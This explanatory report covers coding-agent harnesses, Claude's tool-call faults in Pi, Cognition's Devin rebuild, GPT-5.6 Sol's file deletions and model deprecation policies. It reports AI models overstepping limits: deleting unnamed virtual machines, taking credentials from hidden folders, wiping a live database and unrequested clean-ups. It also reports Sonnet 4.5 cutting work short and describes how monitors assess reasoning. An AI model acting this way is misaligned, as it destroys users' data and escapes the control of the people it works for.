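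There is no evidence that Anthropic deliberately tried to hinder rival harnesses, though such an attempt could produce the same symptoms. The fault also disappears when a developer turns on a feature that Anthropic itself offers.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Ronacher's hypothesis. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that the Claude Code team worked closely with the researchers who train the models. It is therefore plausible that the models are trained in Claude Code, though she did not say they are. She also said that her team ran all its tests on each new model so that the model could directly replace the old one. If those tests run inside Claude Code, the harness would discard any stray fields before they affected a score.

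Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for later Claude models. Ronacher left out Claude Fable because he was unsure whether Anthropic's safety classifiers might switch him to Opus without notice. Anthropic had promised in June to make its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 visible, but it still lost a useful test because of the episode.

### How strict enforcement works

A harness can ask a model to follow a schema and then check the result, as Pi did, or it can have the provider's servers prevent violations while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says developers can turn this on by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. The server then converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next, and limits the model to tokens the grammar allows.

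Suppose Claude has just finished the `newText` string in the example above, and assigns a probability of 80% to the closing brace and 20% to a comma that would introduce another field (the figures are invented). Both required fields are complete and the schema allows no others, so the grammar rules out the comma and the server always picks the brace. The model's weights and its tendency to add a field are unchanged, but that tendency can no longer affect the call.

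Strict enforcement controls only the form of a call, so a call with the wrong `oldText` would still satisfy the schema. Anthropic tells developers that strict mode removes the need to check and retry tool calls, but Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions. A refusal or an answer cut off at the length limit may not match the schema, and a value chosen from a fixed list may be capitalized incorrectly. It would therefore be safer for a harness to check each call.

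The servers also reject requests whose schemas are too large or complex. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, which together can have at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type. Each optional field roughly doubles the size of part of the grammar, and nested objects add to it. The server spends up to 180 seconds compiling a schema, then keeps the result until 24 hours after its last use. Ronacher suspects that these limits are why Claude Code does not use strict mode. Anthropic advises developers with many tools to use it only for those where mistakes cause real problems.

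Constrained decoding may also make answers worse. When a grammar rules out a model's most likely tokens, the server has to choose among less likely ones, and the model must continue from there. This does little harm in the Pi example, because the brace ends a complete edit. It could do more harm if a tool required a date that the model did not know, since the model would have to write some date to finish the call. Ronacher still thinks constrained decoding can lower quality, but the Pi fault made him more favourable to strict enforcement. He gives no measurements of the effect on quality, so his test shows that strict mode stopped the invented fields but not whether it made Claude's edits worse.

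### Pi's repairs

Pi's list format was itself meant to prevent invalid calls. An earlier release had removed a separate format for single edits because, according to Pi's release notes, mixing the two caused repeated failures. By 9 July, a few days after Ronacher's article, Pi had changed the schema to accept edits with invented fields, which is one of the repairs in Claude Code that Ronacher blamed for the problem. Pi may now ignore a field that matters, but the change does not train Claude to make more mistakes, since using a model does not change its weights.

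In August Pi added strict enforcement as an experimental option for its four basic tools, which read, edit and write files and run commands. In the same release, Pi also began accepting a single edit sent without the surrounding list, so it again allowed a second format. The release notes do not list the models that had been sending it.

Anthropic's *Define tools* suggests another remedy for tools with nested objects, which is to include examples of valid calls in the tool's definition. This would not change the schema or the sampling, but Ronacher does not mention trying it.

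### Rebuilding Devin for Sonnet 4.5

Pi needed only small repairs to keep working with the newer models. Nine months earlier, Cognition had redesigned much more of Devin, its commercial coding agent, to take advantage of a new Claude model. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the new version was twice as fast and scored 12% better on an internal test of junior developers' work. Cognition rebuilt Devin rather than just putting Sonnet 4.5 into the old harness because the model worked differently from its predecessors in ways that conflicted with the harness's design.

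The most awkward difference was Sonnet 4.5's response to its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. As a session approached the limit, the model began to summarise its progress and finish tasks quickly. It consistently underestimated the space it had left, so it sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete when there was still plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop it, so the developers had to repeat them at the end. They also found it effective to turn on the test version of a one-million-token window but let Devin use only 200,000 tokens, so that the model never came near the limit it was working to.

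Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to itself, unprompted, in files such as SUMMARY.md. Cognition hoped these notes could replace part of Devin's memory system, but performance fell when the developers relied on them. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and in some sessions the model used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Cognition therefore kept the existing system.

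Other changes had both benefits and drawbacks. The model often ran several commands or read several files at once, which saved time but led to the shortcuts by filling the context window sooner. It also wrote more short tests to check its work, which generally made long jobs more reliable. But when two local servers needed the same port, it wrote a complicated script instead of stopping one of them.

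Cognition, which sells Devin, used its own test. It did not publish a score for Sonnet 4.5 in the unmodified harness, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the redesign. Its account of the shortcuts and poor notes is more persuasive, because a company promoting a new product had little reason to invent them. Cognition kept the old Devin available for customers who preferred it.

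Cognition rebuilt Devin around a particular model, but Pi has to work with many. Willison asked whether harnesses like Pi would need several edit tools so that each model could use the one it handled best. The Claude Code team already writes different system prompts for different Claude models. It kept the full prompt for older models but cut it by 80% for the newest ones, partly because examples that had helped the older models held the newest ones back.

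## GPT-5.6 and the deletion of users' files, summer 2026

The invented fields that Claude added to edits in Pi mostly wasted programmers' time and tokens. Less than a week after Ronacher's article, developers began to report much worse damage from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, which they said had deleted files on their computers and, in one case, cleared a live database. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's new flagship model deletes files on its own* (2026), OpenAI had warned two weeks before the release, in a preview of the model's system card, that Sol was sometimes careless with destructive actions.

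### What OpenAI found before the release

GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on coding jobs at OpenAI. Sol more often went beyond what the user intended, though OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. OpenAI blamed Sol's eagerness to finish the task and its permissive reading of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

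OpenAI compared the two models in simulated coding sessions. It took the beginnings of real sessions by its own staff, some with GPT-5.5 and some with a nearly finished version of Sol, and had both models continue each one. It could not simply rerun the sessions because the original commands had changed files and servers, so another model supplied the result of each command, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a record of earlier commands and their results. To check the realism, OpenAI had Sol compare simulated sessions with the originals and pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated session 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

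An automated monitor then rated the last turn of each session from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, switching off a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI gave the rates only in a chart. It saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. Level 4 requires a broader plan against the user's interests, and OpenAI had not seen Sol act on one.

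Both models started from the same points, so a difference in tasks can't explain the result. The monitor might explain part of the result, because it judged the models largely by their written reasoning. In a separate test, OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier to detect. If the same was true in the simulation, the monitor may have missed more of GPT-5.5's bad actions than of Sol's, which would have made the increase look larger than it was.

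In one of OpenAI's examples of this overreach, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that machine 6 might have held work that nobody had saved to the project's history, and it stopped when the user objected.

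In another case, a job could not read its files in the cloud. The user had asked Sol only to keep the job running, but Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. Nothing was lost, but in both cases Sol worked around an obstacle when it should have asked the user.

OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI staff used widely. System prompts that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, especially on long jobs. It also cautioned that the simulation did not directly measure the risk to the public, because its staff's work differs from customers'.

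### A test of leaving users' changes alone

OpenAI also tested whether the models could finish a coding task without overwriting changes and data that the testers had planted in the workspace.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 88% | 44% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 83% | 44% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 81% | 37% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 73% | 32% |

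Sol's failure rate was 17%, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The combined score shows no difference between the two models because Sol was slightly better at the tasks themselves. Among the runs in which it left the planted changes alone, Sol completed about 53% of the tasks correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

The testers designed the tasks to create conflicts between the job and the user's data, so ordinary users would not experience these rates. OpenAI also didn't say how many tasks it used. A gap of five points could easily be chance with 100 tasks but would be hard to dismiss with 1,000.

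The two models also ran under different conditions. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train this caution into the model, so that it could work more independently without the instructions. GPT-5.5's 88% therefore presumably reflects some help from its prompt, and Sol's score is not directly comparable with those in earlier system cards. Given the same prompt, Sol might even behave more cautiously than GPT-5.5, in which case the missing instructions could account for the whole drop. To find out, OpenAI would have to test both models with and without the extra instructions. The drop still matters in practice, because a user who switched from GPT-5.5 to Sol would get the new model and lose the old instructions.

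OpenAI also tested whether models operating a computer asked for confirmation under a written policy on when to ask. Sol scored 98% on financial transactions and 99% on important messages, compared with 100% and 98% for GPT-5.5. On general confirmations it scored 93%, one point lower than GPT-5.5. Sol seems to have followed explicit rules about asking almost as well as its predecessor and to have gone wrong mainly where it had no rule, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

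### The July reports

The most widely read complaint came on 10 July from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. He wrote that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. His post had 4.5 million views, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that his screenshot showed a command that erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged that he had given the model full access to his computer.

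Three days later, the Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had wiped his company's live production database. His screenshot shows a message from the model that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often clear a database so that each run starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test database. Lemos said that this had never happened to him with any other model.

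A third developer, Joey Kudish, said Sol had finished his task correctly and then started a clean-up he hadn't requested. Sol gave a subagent (a helper that handles part of the job) a wrong or incomplete path, and the subagent began deleting files from his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. Kudish restored the files from backups.

On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The deletions most commonly happened when a user had turned on full access and was running Codex without its sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, and without auto-review, which checks risky actions before Codex carries them out. In these cases, Sol tried to use a setting called `HOME` for a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home directory by mistake.

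### How a clean-up can delete the wrong folder

`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. On a Mac or Linux computer, it normally contains the location of the user's home directory. Programmers sometimes point it to an empty temporary folder during a test, so that the program under test saves its settings there instead of changing the user's real settings. They delete the folder when the test is over.

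Deleting "the folder that `HOME` refers to" is dangerous because the value of `HOME` at that moment determines which folder is deleted. Sottiaux's statement did not explain how Sol lost track of the value, but the table shows one way it could happen. A change to an environment variable normally lasts only as long as the shell where it was made. If the harness opens a new shell for the next command, `HOME` returns to its usual value.

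| Step | `HOME` if the change lasts | `HOME` if a new shell opens after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Point `HOME` to a temporary folder** | Temporary folder | Temporary folder |
| **2. Run the test** | Temporary folder | Temporary folder |
| **3. Delete the folder that `HOME` refers to** | Temporary folder, as intended | The user's home directory |

If the model had stored the temporary folder's location under a new name, that name would have had no value in the new shell, and the deletion would normally have failed. But `HOME` always has a value, and it refers to the folder whose loss would harm users most.

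Claude has made a very similar mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up after coding agents. Anthropic's safeguards flagged the work as risky and switched him to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory, and it did refuse. But the test had stored the home directory's path under a name that its own clean-up step also used, so the clean-up deleted the directory. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have noticed the clash, though nobody appears to have run the same test with it.

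### Mistakes, overreach and permissions

Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake". That fairly describes the `HOME` error, in which the model deleted the wrong folder. It doesn't fit the deletion of the virtual machines, which Sol chose deliberately, and it covers only part of what Lemos and Kudish described.

| Case | Action outside the request | Mistake in carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
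| **Virtual machines at OpenAI** | Deleted machines the user had not named | None reported |
| **Shumer** | None reported | Deleted the user's own files during a clean-up |
| **Lemos** | Ran destructive tests without being asked | Ran them on the live database |
| **Kudish** | Began a clean-up after finishing the task | Passed on a wrong or incomplete path |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A harness can check whether a command would delete a home directory, but it can't easily detect that a user who authorised deleting machine 1 would object to deleting machine 5, because both commands have the same form.

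Permissions determine how much damage either kind of error can do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that under the built-in workspace profile, commands can read most of the computer but can change files only in the project folder, and they have no network access. Under that profile, the operating system would have blocked the deletion of a home directory outside the project, whatever the reason for the command, and the command could not have reached a database on another server. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, wrote that every reported deletion had happened with full access and no sandbox. Sottiaux said only that this was the most common situation.

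The sandbox would not have prevented the failures in OpenAI's overwriting test, since a model must be able to change project files to do its job. The sandbox keeps the project's Git history read-only, so committed versions should survive, but uncommitted edits could still be lost.

The protection can be inconvenient, which makes it harder to blame data loss solely on the people who turned it off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said that Codex could not create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts, so he turned on full access. He later found that about 240 GB of data was missing.

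OpenAI has illustrated the problem with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed to go beyond it, and without auto-review Codex would have interrupted the user for each one. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven, and Codex had to stop and ask the user in only three cases. OpenAI notes that the proportions vary with the task and settings. Still, a person who had to approve 99 harmless requests for every bad one might soon stop reading them, or switch to full access to avoid them.

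Full access also can't explain a difference between two models that both had it. Sottiaux accepted that the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave", even without the safeguards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

### Whether more autonomy caused the deletions

A coding model that asks about everything is of little use on a long job. OpenAI also treats needless questions as a fault, and one of its tests checks whether a model asks for permission when the task is already clear. If training makes a model less likely to stop at obstacles, it will finish more jobs unaided, but it may also sometimes continue when it should stop.

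The simulation is the best evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6. Sol overreached more often than GPT-5.5 from the same starting points, the increase also appeared in real use at OpenAI, and prompts that encouraged persistence could strengthen the effect. OpenAI was well placed to know what it had changed in training, and had little reason to publicise a flaw it had not found. The overwriting test supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the instructions changed. Neither result isolates the effect of the training for autonomy, which would require comparing two versions of Sol that differ only in that training.

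The link to the July deletions is weaker. A more persistent model may run more clean-ups and tests, which gives it more chances to delete the wrong folder. But confusing two values of `HOME` is an ordinary programming error, and a cautious model could make it while doing exactly what the user asked.

The reports don't show how common the deletions were, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sessions they came from. If ten people lost files, the rate would be one in 10,000 over 100,000 sessions with full access, or one in a million over ten million. At the higher rate, a company that ran 500 such sessions a day could expect to lose files about once every 20 working days. Sottiaux said that the deletions happened "extremely rarely" but gave no figure.

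Shumer's post probably also led other people to describe their own losses, while similar losses with less famous models may have attracted little attention. TechCrunch cautioned that complaints from a few users do not prove the model alone was at fault. To show that Sol deleted files more often than GPT-5.5, OpenAI would need the deletion rates for both models among users with the same permissions.

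Earlier models had also deleted users' files. On 7 March 2026, a user running GPT-5.4 with full access lost files from a project, the desktop and other folders, according to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). Another GPT-5.4 user in the same thread asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project, and it started deleting files across the whole drive. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a message from Claude explaining that Claude Code had added a user's home directory to the end of a list of folders to delete.

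Such accidents did not end with Sol. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code session that was supposed to work only on copies of a developer's files. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. When Claude cleaned up, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

The deletion of users' files was therefore not, strictly speaking, a new failure mode. The evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take destructive actions nobody had asked for. It is not known whether it was also more likely to confuse one folder with another.

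### The fixes, and the models that followed

In July Sottiaux promised a detailed postmortem within days. He said OpenAI would change the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. By 20 August the company had patched Codex, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three measures:

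- Codex now tells the model not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`.
- Automated checks look more closely at high-risk deletion commands.
- OpenAI added safety training, by reinforcement learning, against destructive behaviour.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without extra cautionary prompts, and it partly reversed that decision by adding one after the deletions. An instruction about system variables should make the `HOME` error less likely, but it would not have saved the virtual machines or Lemos's database. Stricter checks might catch some other deletions. Only the training targets the model's general tendency to go too far, and it cannot help users until they receive the retrained weights.

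In September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office environments, the model was "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. This is encouraging, but Sol had overreached more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so the comparison does not show that Astra was safer than GPT-5.5.

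OpenAI used monitoring as well as training. In *Path to Astra*, it said the release had required stronger protection against unauthorised actions. Its monitoring system examines both Astra's reasoning and its actions, and can pause or stop an agent that starts to make destructive changes nobody requested, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a monitor depends partly on the model describing its plans openly, as Sol had tended to do. It also has to act quickly, because a single command can erase a folder before anyone can stop it.

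Complaints nevertheless continued with the GPT-6 family. In a bug report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger blamed GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage. Systemd is the software that starts and manages services on many Linux machines. This is one unverified report, so it has the same weakness as the July complaints and doesn't show how often GPT-6 models do such things.

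At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. OpenAI had also found more overreach in GPT-5.6 Sol, but had released that model in July and advised users to supervise it.

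## Why a user cannot fix a hosted model's behaviour

A programmer who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol might have wanted to return to GPT-5.5 permanently. Whether that was possible depended on how they accessed the model. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT and Codex for 14 October 2026, but set no date for removing it from the API. Since 2023, providers have let API customers choose a version and keep it for a limited time, usually little more than a year. They have promised much less to people who use a chat product or a coding tool.

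### From dated snapshots to undated names

When OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, developers could still request the March version by its dated name, gpt-4-0314, which let Chen, Zaharia and Zou compare the two. OpenAI has since shut down the March version, according to Killed by OpenAI, an unofficial list of the company's discontinued products, so outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison.

In 2025 Anthropic advised developers to use dated model names in production and offered aliases ending in "-latest" for experiments. It dropped the dates with Claude 4.6, in February 2026. Its older undated aliases follow the latest version, but Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the new undated names do too.

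OpenAI has done the same. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol* page carries the usual statement that snapshots lock in a version, but the only name it lists is the undated gpt-5.6-sol. Google Cloud's *Model versions* shows the alias gemini-2.0-flash pointing to a stable version named gemini-2.0-flash-001, but gemini-2.5-pro is both an alias and the name of its stable version. With only one name available, a developer cannot request the fixed version instead of the moving one.

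A date in a model's name never fully guaranteed fixed behaviour, as the serving faults of 2025 showed, but developers could at least use it to tell a pinned version from an alias that might later point to a different model.

### What the three providers promise

The table compares the providers' terms in late 2026, based on OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and the pages on model names.

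| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed names** | Dated for many older models, undated for GPT-5.6 Sol | Dated up to Claude 4.5, undated since | Mostly undated |
| **Moving names** | gpt-5.6, chat-latest | claude-opus-4-5, "opus" in Claude Code | gemini-flash-latest, gemini-pro-latest |
| **What should not change** | Performance and behaviour of a snapshot | Weights and configuration of a model ID | The deprecation policy covers dates, not behaviour |
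| **Minimum notice** | Six months; three for specialised variants; perhaps two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | No minimum in the policy |
| **Where the notice applies** | API | API and the cloud platforms Anthropic runs | Gemini API |

OpenAI's broad promise about behaviour is hard to enforce. Chishti and colleagues point out that an ordinary web service usually comes with version numbers and a service agreement, while model providers publish no specification of behaviour that a customer could test against. If GPT-5.6 Sol started putting backticks around its code, a developer could not point to a term that OpenAI had broken.

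Anthropic has kept to its own minimum notice period for retiring models, but with little to spare. Every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 came 60 to 62 days after the warning. In early 2025, customers who used Claude 2 had six months' notice.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. That gave users three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy requires at least six for generally available models. The policy makes an exception for safety and compliance, but OpenAI did not state in its list of shutdowns whether it had used it.

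OpenAI can also change its suggested replacement before the deadline. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an earlier copy of the list shows GPT-5.5 as the replacement for the GPT-5 snapshot that shuts down on 11 December 2026. By November, OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A team that had spent the summer testing its software with GPT-5.5 could still use that model, but OpenAI no longer suggested it as the replacement. The developer who started the thread had asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot shut down. It won't, because OpenAI's later list gives both names the same shutdown date.

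### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the version released in July, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in the system card but called both GPT-5.6 Sol. A programmer could use Sol in ChatGPT to ask about a bug, then select Sol in Codex and get a different model.

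A comparison of the two products that month would have been hard to interpret. If ChatGPT found a bug that Codex missed, the cause could have been a difference in the weights, the system prompt, the tools or the effort setting, although the weights would have been an unlikely explanation before 6 August.

The API added a third name, the alias chat-latest. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that this alias moved to the newest ChatGPT model on the same day, while OpenAI continued to recommend GPT-5.6 Sol for production, so the name gpt-5.6-sol seems to have stayed with the July version. OpenAI listed no fixed name for the August version of Sol, and it moved chat-latest again on 7 October. A developer who preferred the August version could use it for at most two months, under a name that OpenAI had warned would keep changing.

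OpenAI published test results for the August version of Sol, but its safety and factuality tests compared that version with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, rather than with the July version that programmers were using in Codex. The name GPT-5.5 Instant had also covered several versions. OpenAI updated that model in May and June, and its scores changed considerably.

| Share of responses within OpenAI's rules | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
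|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated conversations about self-harm** | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| **Gore** | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| **Sexual content** | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. It considered the August drop in the self-harm score statistically significant but found no increase in bad responses when it tested the model on real traffic. The August Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on hard prompts. These results don't measure coding, but they show that a model's behaviour can change considerably, for better and worse, while its name stays the same.

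### Models that leave the product before the API

Providers tend to remove a model from their own products months before they close it in the API.

| Model | Leaves the chat product | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 15 May 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 14 October 2026, also from Codex | No date announced by mid-November |

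*OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a blogger's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives the first date for GPT-4o. Hong gives the first date for Sonnet 4.5 in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*.

OpenAI's six-month rule would keep the GPT-5.5 API open until at least May 2027. Developers might not want to rely on that, because OpenAI allowed only three months for GPT-4o.

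Subscribers who lose a model can move to the API, but they then pay for each token and have to supply a harness. In *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, Pimpcat described using Codex 5.3 heavily in the command-line program until OpenAI removed it. Pimpcat then stopped paying for large numbers of tokens and went back to coding by hand with GPT-5.5 on the ChatGPT website, giving it one small task at a time. Later, GPT-5.5 seemed to be disappearing too, and its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept losing track of the constraints. The API will still offer gpt-5.3-codex until 1 April 2027.

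Pimpcat's complaint is one person's impression from an uncontrolled comparison, and others in the thread disagreed about the new models. One user cancelled two $200 subscriptions because Sol ignored the project's architecture. Another found GPT-5.6 Terra at least twice as good as GPT-5.5 when given detailed instructions. Pimpcat regained access to GPT-5.5 during the discussion and settled on using Sol to plan and GPT-5.5 to write the code, which depended on OpenAI continuing to offer both models.

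### Old names answered by new models

A request to a retired model fails at Anthropic, but Google has often redirected such requests to another model. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and was automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, at an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. The company also redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, which was designed partly to give shorter answers. Google's release notes gave no advance warning of either change.

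The two approaches suit different programs. A company's nightly job might ask a model to summarise code changes in a fixed data format. If the request fails, the job stops and someone investigates in the morning, but if another model answers, the job may run for weeks with summaries that leave something out. For a help window on a website, though, a slightly different answer is usually better than an error message.

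In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether to expect a preview model to be shut down or its name to be redirected to a newer model. Google has done both. It shut some previews down, but after it retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, with 11 days' notice, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone replying in the thread promised at least two weeks' notice for previews, which may be a newer rule.

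Even an announced shutdown date may change. In June 2026 Google listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September it said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice" to people who had already used them. A team that had hurried to replace the model before October would have done so earlier than necessary.

A provider can also send a request to another model when a safety classifier flags it, as with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop a job partway, so the same job might finish one day and stop partway on another if OpenAI adjusted the monitor in between.

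### Settings, custom models and managed harnesses

Developers used to have some control over how a hosted model chose tokens, for example through the temperature setting. Google deprecated this setting and two related ones in July 2026, and Anthropic removed all three from the October version of its API. Older versions of Anthropic's API still accept them, but only for older models. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature either. It also does not return token probabilities, so outsiders cannot run the most sensitive tests for unannounced changes. Astra lacks the "none" effort level that GPT-5.6 Sol offers, so developers who use Sol without reasoning cannot keep that setting when they switch to Astra.

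Customers who train their own version of a hosted model can't keep it. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down every fine-tuned version. A company that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its version on 14 January 2027. It would have to train a replacement before 6 January, when OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs even from existing customers.

The harness has so far been the layer that users could most easily keep unchanged, because it runs on their own machines, but providers now offer to run it too. OpenAI introduced a managed version of the Codex harness in September 2026, and by the end of October it had changed the point at which the harness shortens long conversations. Developers could switch back to the old behaviour. The September version of Google's Antigravity agent used different tool names and edited files by replacing a range of lines, where the previous version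 had rewritten the whole file. Developers who ran these tools on their own computers had 18 days to adapt before Google shut the old version down. Claude had trouble with an unfamiliar edit format in Pi, so a change of this kind could affect the quality of the edits as well as the code that handles them.

### Access through another company

Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform or another company's product, and that company can withdraw the model before its developer does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers and hosted models, gives customers 14 days' notice before it removes a model, but it may adjust that period to fit the schedule of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

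Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so customers may still be able to use a model there after Anthropic has retired it. But a developer who switches platforms to keep using the same weights also gets a different serving stack.

### Why providers retire old models

Anthropic says it retires old models because it needs the computers that run them for new ones. Google gave a similar reason for restricting access to Gemini 2.5.

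To produce a token, a server's chips have to read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve all the requests being processed at the time, but only if they are for the same model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one copy of a model occupies eight chips. A popular model might keep those chips busy with 500 requests a minute. An old model that receives only 10 a minute still occupies all eight, so each request takes up 50 times as much chip time. The provider could load the old model only when someone asks for it, but the user would have to wait for it to load.

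GPT-4o accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI says some API customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Where customers can pay to keep a model running, cost is probably a bigger obstacle than safety.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a group of old GPT snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives two further reasons for doing so, which are to improve reliability and to make it easier for developers to choose a model. The second reason has some merit, since people are more likely to stay with a poor choice when the list of models is long. It is less convincing to developers who had already chosen and tested a snapshot.

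Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, some users lose a model they value and researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Restoring access would help researchers more than a company whose software had stopped working in the meantime.

### The faults that a fixed version keeps

Keeping an old version also keeps its mistakes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, a bug in how they encoded images made them worse at visual tasks, including operating a computer. OpenAI fixed the bug three days later without changing the models' names, and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The bug would have remained if OpenAI had promised not to change the models, but fixing it made any test results from those three days out of date.

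OpenAI could fix that fault without new weights, but a fault in the weights is harder to fix. After GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files, OpenAI added training against destructive actions. Customers could benefit from that training only if OpenAI replaced the weights behind the model name they used, or if they switched to another name. Replacing the weights would break the promise of a fixed version, and switching would expose customers to everything else that had changed.

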